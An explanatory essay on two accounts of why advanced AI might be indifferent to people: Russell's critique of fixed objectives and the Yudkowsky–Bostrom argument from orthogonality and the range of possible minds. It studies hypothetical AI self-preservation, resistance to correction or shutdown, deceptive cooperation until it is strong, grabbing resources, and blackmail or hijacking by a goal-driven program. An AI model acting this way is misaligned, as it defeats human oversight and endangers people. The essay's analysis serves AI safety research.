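# Fixed objectives or the range of possible minds: two explanations of why advanced AI might be indifferent to people

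## What it means for an AI to be indifferent to people

In the literature on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), an AI is indifferent to people if it places no value on them for their own sake. Harm to people then affects its choices only if the harm affects its goals. Several researchers see indifference, more than hostility, as the way a very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, and they offer two explanations of how such an AI might come about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell blames the practice of building machines to optimize fixed objectives, which he considers a design mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on AI risk since the early 2000s, starts from the claim that minds that care about people make up a small part of the range of possible minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from the same claim but draws more cautious conclusions.

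### Indifference, malice and incompetence

In 2015 a teacher of AI asked the physicist Stephen Hawking how to answer students who worry about evil machines. The teacher thought the real danger was the ordinary one that complex code behaves unpredictably in unusual cases. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints Hawking's reply that the risk lies in competence. Hawking asked the teacher to imagine running a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill. The person in charge would drown the ants without having anything against them.

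Indifference differs from both malice and incompetence. A child who kicks apart an anthill for fun acts from malice, because the child wants to hurt the ants and would go looking for them if they moved. An engineer whose dam bursts and floods an anthill in a valley she meant to keep dry is incompetent, and a better engineer would have spared the ants. In Hawking's example, the engineer floods the anthill by filling a reservoir as planned, so a better engineer would only flood it sooner. People who worry about indifference therefore do not expect the problem to go away as AI improves.

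An indifferent agent can still behave well if it has other reasons to. If the law fined builders for every anthill they flooded, a project manager who didn't care about ants would still move them, but would stop once the law lapsed. So good conduct is weak evidence of concern.

### Objectives, final goals and instrumental goals

An objective is what people build or train a system to optimize. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes its main forms. A route-finding program gets a cost function, such as minutes of travel, and a test for whether it has arrived, and it finds the sequence of actions that reaches the destination with the lowest total cost. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, gets a reward function and a discount factor γ, usually a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It learns a rule for choosing actions that maximizes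 the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step. Economists use a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. None of these formulas has a term for the welfare of bystanders unless somebody adds one.

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. Filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for almost everyone who does it, because they file to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they value.

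Saying that a machine "wants" something here does not imply that it has feelings. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong suggests an informal test, which is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. Russell also sees no need to assume that a machine becomes conscious and invents purposes of its own. An objective is what the builders give the system, and a final goal is what the finished system pursues. The two are the same in a simple planning program, but whether they are the same in a system that learns is disputed.

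### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that nobody should count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to realize on its own that people matter. His orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry, as he pictures intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at nearly every point of the graph.

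His reason depends on what he means by intelligence, which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A search for the best means takes the end as given, so the same search can serve any end. Armstrong points out that this is almost trivial for the textbook rational agent. Such an agent maximizes a utility function, and a programmer could replace that function with another without changing how the agent plans or calculates expected results.

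Human beings and neural networks have no separate utility function that anyone could swap, so Armstrong needs another argument for them. He argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe that, for some goal G, no efficient real-world algorithm pursues G. They must then accept that a society with a million years, huge resources and every motive to design such an algorithm would fail, and that no training or evolution could produce one. They must also accept that a determined human society could not successfully pursue G itself, since it too would count as such an algorithm. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and it is hard to disagree with him for goals as simple as making paperclips.

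The main philosophical objection comes from people who think that moral truths exist and that anyone who fully grasps them will act on them. Bostrom does not try to refute this view. He answers that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truth. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly around this preference. The answer succeeds partly because Bostrom defines intelligence so narrowly. It leaves open whether a particular machine would in fact have planning ability without moral insight, and a critic who thinks it would not has to explain how the two are connected.

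Armstrong acknowledges that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down will not get much done. These exceptions matter little to the argument. A more important limit is that Bostrom's claim is about what is possible. A brilliant machine could care only about the digits of pi, but that does not show that anybody will build one. Bostrom adds that such a machine would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare, but this separate claim needs its own support. Armstrong observes that real designers will aim for a small part of the range of possible goals, and he treats the thesis mainly as a warning to them that intelligence alone will not make a machine good. Showing that an AI probably will be indifferent,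 and not only that it could be, takes another premise, and Russell and Yudkowsky supply different ones.

### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom thinks we can predict some of what a superintelligent agent (one far more capable than any human) would do, even if final goals can vary so widely, because agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek some of the same means. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis and credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with pioneering work on the idea.

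Survival is the plainest case, because an agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more for that goal if it still exists. It therefore has a reason to keep existing even if it places no value on its own existence. It has a similar reason to stop others from changing its final goals, since a later version of itself with different goals would no longer work for the present ones. Better reasoning and technology help with most projects, as do matter and energy, which a mature technology could put to almost any use.

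Even an agent with a modest goal can have reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips and that always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose it has made them and is 99.9 percent sure that all 32 meet the specification. Another inspection might make it 99.99 percent sure. If inspecting uses up nothing the agent values, even this tiny gain gives inspecting a higher expected utility than stopping, and more equipment allows more inspections. The example depends on those conditions, and an agent that stopped once it was sure enough, or that counted resource use as a drawback, would not behave this way.

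Bostrom lists other substantial exceptions. An agent might change its final goals so that partners can trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with good advisers may gain little from becoming more intelligent itself. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't gather resources easily, or whose equally powerful rivals already hold them. The case for convergence is strongest for a single agent with very advanced technology, no serious rivals, and a goal it can always achieve slightly better with more resources.

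### Why indifference would be dangerous

Together, the two theses form the usual argument that an indifferent AI would be dangerous. Suppose a superintelligent agent's only final goal is to calculate digits of pi. More computers mean more digits, so it has a reason to gather matter and energy without limit, and to remove anything that might switch it off or change its goal. People matter to that goal because they might interfere with it and because, as Bostrom notes, they "certainly constitute physical resources". Yudkowsky wrote, in his best-known sentence on the subject, that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that it has another use for your atoms.

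In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that an AI indifferent to people would kill them rather than leave them alone and use the rest of a large universe. It would take both the sun's energy and the energy stored in living things, as long as collecting each yielded more energy than it used. Taking the sun's energy would be enough to kill everyone, because the Earth would freeze. Soares also argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival to the first. Getting rid of people may be easier for the AI than guarding against whatever they build next.

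Soares also explains why some animals do well among humans. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and many of the remaining horses exist because some people like them. On his view, an AI would not kill people if it liked having them around more than it liked whatever else it could make from the same materials. The argument is therefore about agents that do not value people for their own sake, and it does not apply to an agent that values them enough.

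On this argument, an indifferent AI may cooperate with people at first, because while it depends on them, cooperation may be its best way to get more digits of pi. Bostrom grants that designers might even set things up so that serving human welfare remains the AI's best way to achieve its goal. He worries that the AI would behave well only as long as that arrangement lasted. Once it expected more digits from a world without people, the same goal and reasoning would lead it to act against them.

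### Who makes the two arguments, and where they differ

Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. More than 1,500 universities use the book, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. According to its *About* page, the center aims to turn AI research away from the capability to achieve arbitrary objectives and towards provably beneficial behaviour.

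Yudkowsky founded MIRI, under another name, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. According to MIRI, the purpose was to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had realized that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to this problem. He and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to his *Media resources and contact information* page, Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. He also wrote *Superintelligence* (2014).

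All three accept the danger. When the economist Bryan Caplan doubted it, Yudkowsky gave him a list of statements and asked which he denied. The list in Caplan (2016) begins with orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Russell reaches a similar conclusion without relying on either term. In *If We Succeed* he warns that machines may take pre-emptive steps to ensure they achieve a stated objective, and that people may lose control altogether. He ends by quoting Bostrom's judgment that controlling AI may be "the essential task of our age".

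Russell and MIRI disagree first about where an AI's goals come from. In his 2022 essay, Russell writes that the dangerous objectives are "ones that we ourselves have inserted", and that the fault is ours because we cannot state what we want completely and correctly. *The problem* (MIRI, 2025) starts from the claim that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. If training can leave a machine with a goal that nobody chose, a better objective may not be enough. Russell has since described another source of goals. According to the Hindustan Times, he said at the newspaper's Leadership Summit that AI trained to imitate people is likely to acquire human objectives, including the wish to stay alive.

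A second dispute concerns objective uncertainty. Russell proposes building machines that try to satisfy human preferences but have only a probability distribution over what those preferences are. He argues that such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their decision is evidence of what they want. Critics on Yudkowsky's side question whether the machine would still have this reason once it had learned all it expects to learn.

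Russell and MIRI also differ over how hard the problem is. Russell thinks researchers have been working from a mistaken definition of AI, which they could replace, although he lists many open problems in doing so. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

Russell's and MIRI's priorities follow from their explanations of why AI might be indifferent to people. In 2022 Russell asked researchers to rebuild each branch of AI without assuming that the machine knows its objective. MIRI now wants AI development to stop altogether until someone solves the alignment problem.

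## Russell's argument that fixed objectives are the mistake

Russell traces the danger to a definition of intelligence that AI researchers adopted in the 1940s and 1950s. He makes the argument in his 2022 essay and in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). It has five premises:

1. People are intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their objectives.
2. AI researchers applied the same definition to machines.
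3. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people have to supply them.
4. People can seldom state what they want completely and correctly.
5. A capable machine pursues the objective it has anyway, mistakes included.

Russell concludes that more capable machines will make mistakes in their objectives more harmful, and that people may lose the power to correct those mistakes. He calls this way of building AI the standard model: "we feed objectives into them, and off they go".

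### Where the definition came from

Russell traces the idea that intelligence concerns means rather than ends back to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about how to reach an end and take the end itself for granted. In the seventeenth century the theologian Antoine Arnauld accounted for uncertainty by proposing that people choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. One condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

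Russell considers it reasonable to call people intelligent when they are good at achieving their objectives, because those objectives are their own. He thinks researchers made a mistake when they applied the same definition to machines. They counted a machine as intelligent if it was good at achieving whatever objective somebody gave it, regardless of whether achieving it did anyone any good.

Route-finding programs and reinforcement learning systems both fit the standard model, and so does much work outside AI. Engineers who design control systems for everything from jumbo jets to insulin pumps minimize a cost function, which typically measures how far the system strays from the behaviour they want. Statisticians minimize a loss function, which penalizes prediction errors. Economists design policies to maximize people's utility or a company's profit. In each case somebody writes down a quantity,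 and a procedure makes it as large or as small as possible.

Russell grants that the scheme is extremely powerful, and its record in these fields is a reason to doubt that it is simply a mistake. But the older uses mostly involve machines that can do very little. Although a bad cost function in an insulin pump could kill a patient, the pump cannot stop a nurse from disconnecting it.

### The King Midas problem

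The "King Midas problem" is the name Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives to the difficulty of stating what one wants. In the legend, Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and regretted it after touching his food, his drink and his family. He did want gold, but his wish went wrong because it left out other things he cared about, which he had no reason to think of until they were at risk.

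Their example of a self-driving car shows how much a stated objective can leave out. Suppose engineers tell the car to arrive safely. Every trip carries some risk from other drivers, so a car designed only for safety would never leave the garage. The engineers must decide how much risk to accept in order to make progress, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake for the passenger's comfort. Few people could answer these questions precisely in advance.

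People seldom have to state their objectives precisely to each other. In GoTranscript's *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*, Russell points out that someone who asks for a cup of coffee does not mean it to be the other person's life's mission. The other person already knows not to kill everyone else in Starbucks to get the coffee before closing time. A machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee has no such concerns unless somebody adds them.

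A very intelligent machine might work out what the person meant, but if the orthogonality thesis is right, understanding that Midas wanted to eat would not by itself stop it from turning his bread to gold.

Russell and Norvig accept that engineers can correct a system's objective through testing in a laboratory or a simulation, where AI systems have spent most of their history. Engineers there can reset the system and try again. They may not get a second try with a system that acts in the world, and Russell and Norvig warn in their textbook that a wrong objective does more harm the more intelligent the system is. An ordinary chess program can only choose moves. A program also built to win, but able to reason and act beyond the board, might blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to make noise, or hijack other computers for processing power.

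### Why an omitted concern gets damaged

An incomplete objective can be dangerous because a machine pursuing it may harm things the objective does not mention. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) gives the example of a household robot that is told to cook a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house, and cooks the cat. The robot's objective includes protein but not the cat's place in the family. Russell's own example, in the GoTranscript interview, is a machine that sets out to make the oceans less acidic and finds a very efficient chemical reaction that also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

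The same thing can happen with an ordinary school timetable. Suppose a school for young musicians divides 50 teaching hours a month between music and maths. An exam measures what the pupils gain from maths, but nobody measures what they gain from music. Suppose also that the benefit of each subject equals the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour helps less than the one before. The school starts with 1 hour of maths and lets a program set the timetable to maximize the measured benefit.

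| Hours of maths | Hours of music | Benefit of maths (measured) | Benefit of music (not measured) | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 25 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 49 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 50 | 0 | 7.07 | 0 | 7.07 |

At first the program helps, because the pupils were learning too little maths. Past the halfway point, each hour it moves does more harm than good, but the exam results keep improving, so the program continues. Moving the last hour adds about 0.07 to the benefit of maths and takes away 1 from the benefit of music. The program takes the hours because it can use them for maths, not out of hostility to music.

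Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, working at Russell's center at Berkeley, prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. The person benefits from more of any feature, but the features compete for limited resources. The robot's score rises whenever a feature in its objective increases.

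The first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature it was not told about will be at its lowest possible level. Suppose the robot had settled while one of these features was still above its minimum. It could then lower that feature slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that counts towards its score. This would increase its score, so the state it had settled on could not have been its best.

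The lowest possible level might still be tolerable. In the school example it means no music, which leaves the total only a little below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also work out when the loss can grow without limit. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or bad for the person, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very far. The first condition tends to hold when extra amounts of a good become less valuable or require giving up more of everything else. When both conditions hold, the loss can grow without limit whichever features the designer mentioned, as long as some are missing.

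The result depends on features competing with one another, but in practice some support each other. A farmer who wants only milk has a reason to keep the cows healthy, since sick cows give less milk. The model also assumes that the robot can always make more progress on its objective. These assumptions are questionable for most of today's flawed targets. They are more plausible for a very capable machine, which could turn more of the world into resources for its objective and might find a way to produce milk without cows.

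The theorem also applies to machines that have some concern for people. A machine whose objective includes human health but leaves out human freedom would have some final concern for people, but it could still take away their freedom whenever that improved their health.

### Russell's example of content recommendation

Russell's main example from current technology is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Companies typically design it to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. In *Human Compatible* Russell claims that the software did this by changing users so that their clicks became easier to predict, which worked better than learning what each user likes. He thinks people with more extreme political views are more predictable, so making people more extreme increases click-through. He blamed the software for the resurgence of fascism and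 suggested that it might end the European Union and NATO. He drew the lesson that "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" in his slides for *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

The claim that the software learned to change people is harder to establish than the easily accepted claim that clicks are a poor measure of what is good for users. A system that chooses each item for its chance of an immediate click gains nothing from making a user more predictable next month, although it may change the user by accident. A system that maximizes clicks over many months does have the incentive Russell describes, but that does not prove that any company's software found and used this strategy.

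The political claims need even more evidence. Testing them would require comparing people who saw the recommendations with similar people who did not, and separating the effect of the recommendations from that of television, the economy and other political influences. Russell does not base his argument on such a comparison. He later wrote, more cautiously, that the effect may be contributing to polarization and extremism.

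Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also use content recommendation as an example. Their hypothetical designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but gives the software only the first two as its objective. The total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. It eventually falls whichever two the designer picks. These results come from a model with four variables and use no data from a real platform, so they are not evidence about what social media has done.

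Social media may not be a clear case of the King Midas problem either. A company that earns money from clicks may have stated its own objective quite accurately. If it left out its users' interests because it did not share them, better ways of specifying objectives would not have helped. The example illustrates well how a simple objective could do widespread harm, but it is weak evidence for the scale of harm that Russell first claimed.

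### When a fixed objective is safe

Russell thinks some fixed objectives are safe. In his 2022 essay, he treats the standard model as an extreme special case of the approach he prefers. The standard model applies when people can specify the relevant objectives completely and correctly "within the machine's scope of action". Chess and finding the shortest route on a map both have built-in objectives, and a program that can only choose moves or routes can pursue them safely.

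Whether an objective is complete enough depends on what the machine can do. Winning is a complete enough objective for a program that can only move pieces, but not for one that could blackmail its opponent. An objective that is safe in a weak machine can therefore become dangerous in a strong one. This may be why the standard model served AI well for decades, and why Russell expects it to fail as machines become more capable.

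Russell holds that people give machines their dangerous objectives, so he needs no theory of how strange an artificial mind might be. This view also makes him fairly hopeful. Russell and Norvig write that if superhuman AI were a black box from outer space, it would be wise to open it cautiously. But people design AI systems, so a machine that took control would be the result of a design failure, and engineers can look for the source of a failure. This reassurance depends on the machine ending up with the objective people gave it, and Yudkowsky disputes that this happens in systems that learn.

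### Russell's three principles

Russell wants to replace the standard model with objective uncertainty. His 2020 slides reduce the design to three principles:

1. The machine's goal is to satisfy human preferences.
2. The machine is uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour provides evidence about them.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean how people would rank whole futures, taking into account everything they care about. People do not have to write these preferences down for the machine, and the machine does not have to share their tastes. In Conn's account, a robot that watches someone's morning routine could learn that coffee matters to that person without wanting any itself. Russell counts many kinds of behaviour as evidence of preferences, including commands, choices, failures to act, and the objects and institutions people have made.

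Under Russell's principles, a machine would treat an instruction as evidence about what a person wants, whereas a machine built on the standard model would take it as the objective. Russell told Conn that what people ask for is "not ground truth". Given Midas's wish, Russell's machine would ask whether he meant to include his food, drink and relatives. It might suggest that he point at an object and say a magic word whenever he wanted it turned to gold.

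Russell expects such machines to ask permission, accept correction and let people switch them off. He and his colleagues tested this claim in a small model called the off-switch game.

The machine must be both uncertain about people's preferences and able to learn more about them. Suppose a gardening robot doesn't know whether its owner is fond of an old tree that shades the vegetables. If it can never find out, the best it can do is weigh the two possibilities by their probabilities and act on the average. It then behaves exactly like a machine with a single fixed objective. If it can ask the owner, it does better to ask than to act on the average. Russell therefore thinks the main difference between the two models is whether the machine keeps getting information about preferences from people while it runs.

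### What exactly is the mistake?

The phrase "fixed objective" leaves some doubt about whether Russell objects to giving a machine any objective, to fixing the objective, or to choosing the wrong one.

Russell cannot mean that machines should have no objective, because his own design has a permanent one, which is to satisfy human preferences. Only the machine's beliefs about what people prefer change. A sceptic could say that this is the standard model with a better objective. The designers still have to specify what counts as a preference and how to infer preferences from behaviour, and they could get this wrong too. Russell admits that people often act against their own preferences, which makes the inference hard. His proposal therefore still depends on specifying some things correctly. But his machine could correct a mistaken belief about whether Midas wants golden bread, whereas a machine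 with the fixed objective of making gold would have no reason to.

Russell accepts that a complete and correct objective would be safe, so choosing the wrong one is clearly part of the problem. Yet a wrong objective does not always do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot could keep every feature omitted from its objective at the present level, any increase in its score would make the person better off. Designing such a robot would be hard, because the list of things to protect is long and partly unknown.

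They also consider a person who replaces the objective at regular intervals. In the school, the head teacher could tell the program to maximize the benefit of music once the hours were evenly split and music had started to suffer. This guarantees an improvement only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the robot might destroy a great deal of music for a tiny gain in maths, there is no guarantee, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

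How capable the machine is also matters. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study fixed objectives that score outcomes, as opposed to ones that score actions directly, such as imitating what people do. They point out that an untrained humanoid robot would probably fall over and lie there, doing neither good nor harm. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to suit it. They then ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it. Their lower bound is

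I ≥ D / p

where I is the amount of information in bits. D measures the gap between acceptable performance and what an agent would achieve with an arbitrary objective. The number p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If p is small, the designer cannot simply describe one good outcome, because that outcome will probably be out of reach. The objective has to identify a great many good outcomes so that the agent can reach at least one.

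The bound depends heavily on the assumed numbers. Suppose acceptable performance is 0.5 on a scale whose maximum is 1, an arbitrary objective yields about 0.001, and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Modern AI systems train on far more text than that, although only some of it shows what people value. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an AI that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

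The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Real preferences are often related, so anyone who learns that Midas does not want golden bread can guess that he does not want golden soup either. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, but they still treat the groups' values as unrelated. An AI that could generalize well across human values might need much less information than they suggest.

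A flawed objective can provably be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited by the right amount. The danger therefore arises when the objective is incomplete, the machine pursues it very effectively, and nobody can correct it in time. The mathematician Norbert Wiener included the last condition in a 1960 warning that Russell quotes, writing that people had better be sure of the purpose of a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively".

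Engineers could keep the standard model and update the objective often, but Marklund and colleagues leave open whether this would prevent a catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee depends on the robot letting people change its objective, and a capable machine may have the reason Bostrom describes to protect its present goals. Russell's proposal is meant to remove that reason by having the machine treat the head teacher's correction as information about what it was trying to achieve all along.

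## The argument from the range of possible minds

Russell begins with the objective people give a machine, while Yudkowsky begins with all the minds anyone could build, which he calls mind design space. He asks how many of these minds would care about people, and pictures the space as a map on which humans occupy one tiny dot.

He warns against imagining AI as human, and he claims that almost any kind of mind is possible and that minds that care about people are rare. Of these three points, only the last can make indifference probable, and only with a further premise about how people come to build one of these minds rather than another.

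### The warning against imagining AI as human

Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different because people are used to comparing human beings with one another. Their brains had the same layers, types of neuron and neurotransmitters, and someone who saw the two brains side by side might not be able to tell whose was whose. Bostrom infers that human minds form a small, tight cluster among all possible minds, though he adds that seemingly small differences can have large effects on how a brain works.

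Yudkowsky (2006) gives an evolutionary reason why members of a species are so alike, in a chapter he drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Suppose an organ needs ten genes to work, and half the population carries each gene, independently of the others. Only 1 animal in 1,024 (2¹⁰) will have the working organ, so natural selection has little to favour. A complex organ can evolve only if almost every member of the species already has most of its parts. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Nothing similar keeps AI designs alike, and Yudkowsky writes that two of them might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

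People find this hard to keep in mind even when they accept it. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil told people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. When people answered questions about the stories or retold them, they tended to treat Uncomp as something like a person, although less than another group did with God.

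The warning applies to both hopeful and fearful predictions. An intelligent person might be kind, or might resent taking orders, but neither is a good reason to expect the same of a machine. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) dismiss as science fiction the idea that AIs will rebel because they resent their low status, as a primate might. Bostrom thinks an AI could be stranger than an alien, because an alien that evolved would plausibly care about food, injury or its offspring, and an AI need not.

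The argument shows only that an AI need not have human motives. This removes a bad reason to expect kindness but gives no reason to expect indifference. An AI's builders may have made it resemble people in some respects. Bostrom says that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the original's motives, and that if designers are competent enough to choose an AI's goal, others can predict its behaviour from what the designers wanted. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them a link to human minds that a machine for counting grains of sand would lack. Whether they acquire human motives from that writing or only the ability to imitate them depends on training, not on the size of mind design space.

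### Almost any mind is possible

In a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky considered only minds that can be fully described in a trillion bits or fewer. Each bit is either 0 or 1, so there are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion such descriptions. A claim that all these minds do something therefore has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one does has that many chances to be true. Yudkowsky concluded that almost any logically consistent property belongs to at least one of these minds.

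It follows, as the orthogonality thesis also implies, that some possible mind is very capable and indifferent to people, and by the same reasoning that another is equally capable and devoted to them. Yudkowsky concluded that people should resist generalizing about all possible minds, whether by saying that every mind does something or that none does. He did not use the argument to predict that AI would be indifferent. He called it a trick question to ask what "AIs" will do, because the word, like a word for everything that isn't a duck, covers so many different things.

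In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom cautions that although almost any combination of intelligence and final goal may be logically possible, it does not follow that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy in practice. This applies to arbitrary goals as well as to ones that respect people, and it would hold even if researchers already knew how to build the intelligence. Showing that a friendly or an indifferent superintelligence is possible therefore does not show that engineers will build one.

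It is easy to slip from a claim about what is possible to one about what is probable without noticing. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this complaint about *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong's defence of the orthogonality thesis. Its author thinks Armstrong means that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible. But the wording more naturally suggests that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation, a far stronger claim that Armstrong's arguments do not support.

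A bicycle lock shows the difference between how many possibilities there are and how likely each one is. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, and 366 of them are dates written as a day and a month. Knowing that all the combinations exist doesn't help a thief. If owners picked their combinations at random, he would have no reason to bother with dates, because fewer than 4 in 100 combinations are dates. But if half of all owners use a birthday, at least half of all locks will open to a date, however rare dates are among the combinations. The thief has to know how people choose their combinations to judge how likely each one is.

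### Why caring about people might be a small target

Yudkowsky thinks that friendly minds are rare because human values are complicated. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to create, sets out this claim in detail. Suppose programmers had to finish an AI's goal in advance, so that the AI could learn nothing more about what people want. According to the article, the goal would have to contain a large amount of information, and an AI with any simple goal would do things people found unacceptable. The article measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A million zeros in a row are simple by this measure because a very short program can print them.

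The argument goes beyond the orthogonality thesis. If a goal of doing right by people took only slightly more code than a goal of making diamonds, nice AIs might be easy to build even though not all AIs would be nice. The article therefore also argues that human values contain many independent facts, that no simple principle sums them up, and that small errors in specifying them destroy most of what people care about.

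To support the claim that the facts are independent, the article uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace and adventure. Most people value freedom for more than the happiness it brings, although in daily life a little more freedom often makes a person happier. A powerful machine that cared only about happiness would look for the most effective way to produce it, and might fill the universe with brains set to maximum happiness and no freedom at all. Most people would think something had gone badly wrong, which they would not if they wanted freedom only because it made them happy.

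The article illustrates the same point with an imaginary conversation. A programmer asks an AI to create worthwhile happiness, and the AI proposes vast numbers of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After the programmer explains the problem, the AI suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. After more explanation, it suggests a person living in a convincing simulation, and the programmer has to add that friendships should be with real people. Each correction supplies a fact that the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

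The argument that no simple principle can capture human values is weaker. It relies partly on the fact that fewer than one in 10²⁴ of all 1,000-byte strings can be shortened to 990 bytes. That makes a random string very unlikely to be compressible that far, but evolution and culture did not produce human values at random. The first thousand bytes of pi also look patternless, yet a short program can print them. Arbital grants that there is no general proof against every simple principle. The failure of actual attempts, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure, is better evidence.

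Arbital calls the claim about small errors the fragility of value. An AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes needed to describe a good life might create none of the value, rather than 95 percent of it. For example, it might understand everything about a good life except that somebody has to be conscious to live it. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so might repeat the same best day for ever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could get that close could probably also keep the AI from acting until they had finished.

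These examples show that some omissions would be ruinous, but not that most would be. A machine that misjudged how much people like marmalade would not ruin the future. If almost any error were fatal, handing the future to a stranger would be nearly as bad as handing it to a machine, because people's values differ in many details. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people share a huge number of values they seldom notice. That is plausible, but it suggests that a mind could differ from any particular person in many ways and still be acceptable, as long as it had the values that matter most.

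### Why skill might generalize better than values

Complexity also affects how a learning system applies what it has learned to new cases. According to Arbital, factual reasoning has a simple core, which is roughly to prefer simple explanations and revise beliefs in light of evidence. Natural selection rewarded people's ancestors for finding fruit and noticing plots against them, and their descendants used the same abilities to work out how planets move. An AI that answers many kinds of factual questions correctly might likewise become good at questions unlike any in its training.

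According to the article, values have no such core. An AI that behaves well in three kinds of situation may therefore behave badly in a fourth, even though its planning and reasoning still work there.

This argument has a gap, because what people value is a matter of fact. A machine with excellent factual reasoning could learn a great deal about human values, including how they apply to new cases. It would still need a reason to act on that knowledge, but a fairly short goal might supply one, such as finding out what people want and helping them get it.

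Arbital explicitly allows for indirect goals of this kind, and here Yudkowsky's early work comes closest to Russell's. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested in 2010 that an AI might learn human values by watching people, asking them questions and scanning their brains, instead of following a fixed list. In a footnote to their 2025 web page, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody has to identify every human desire and give it a weight. They say an AI could in theory adopt a goal that refers to human beings and whatever they are trying to do. But they think it would be hard to make the AI care about the right notions of "humanity" and of what people are trying to do, and hopeless with current methods.

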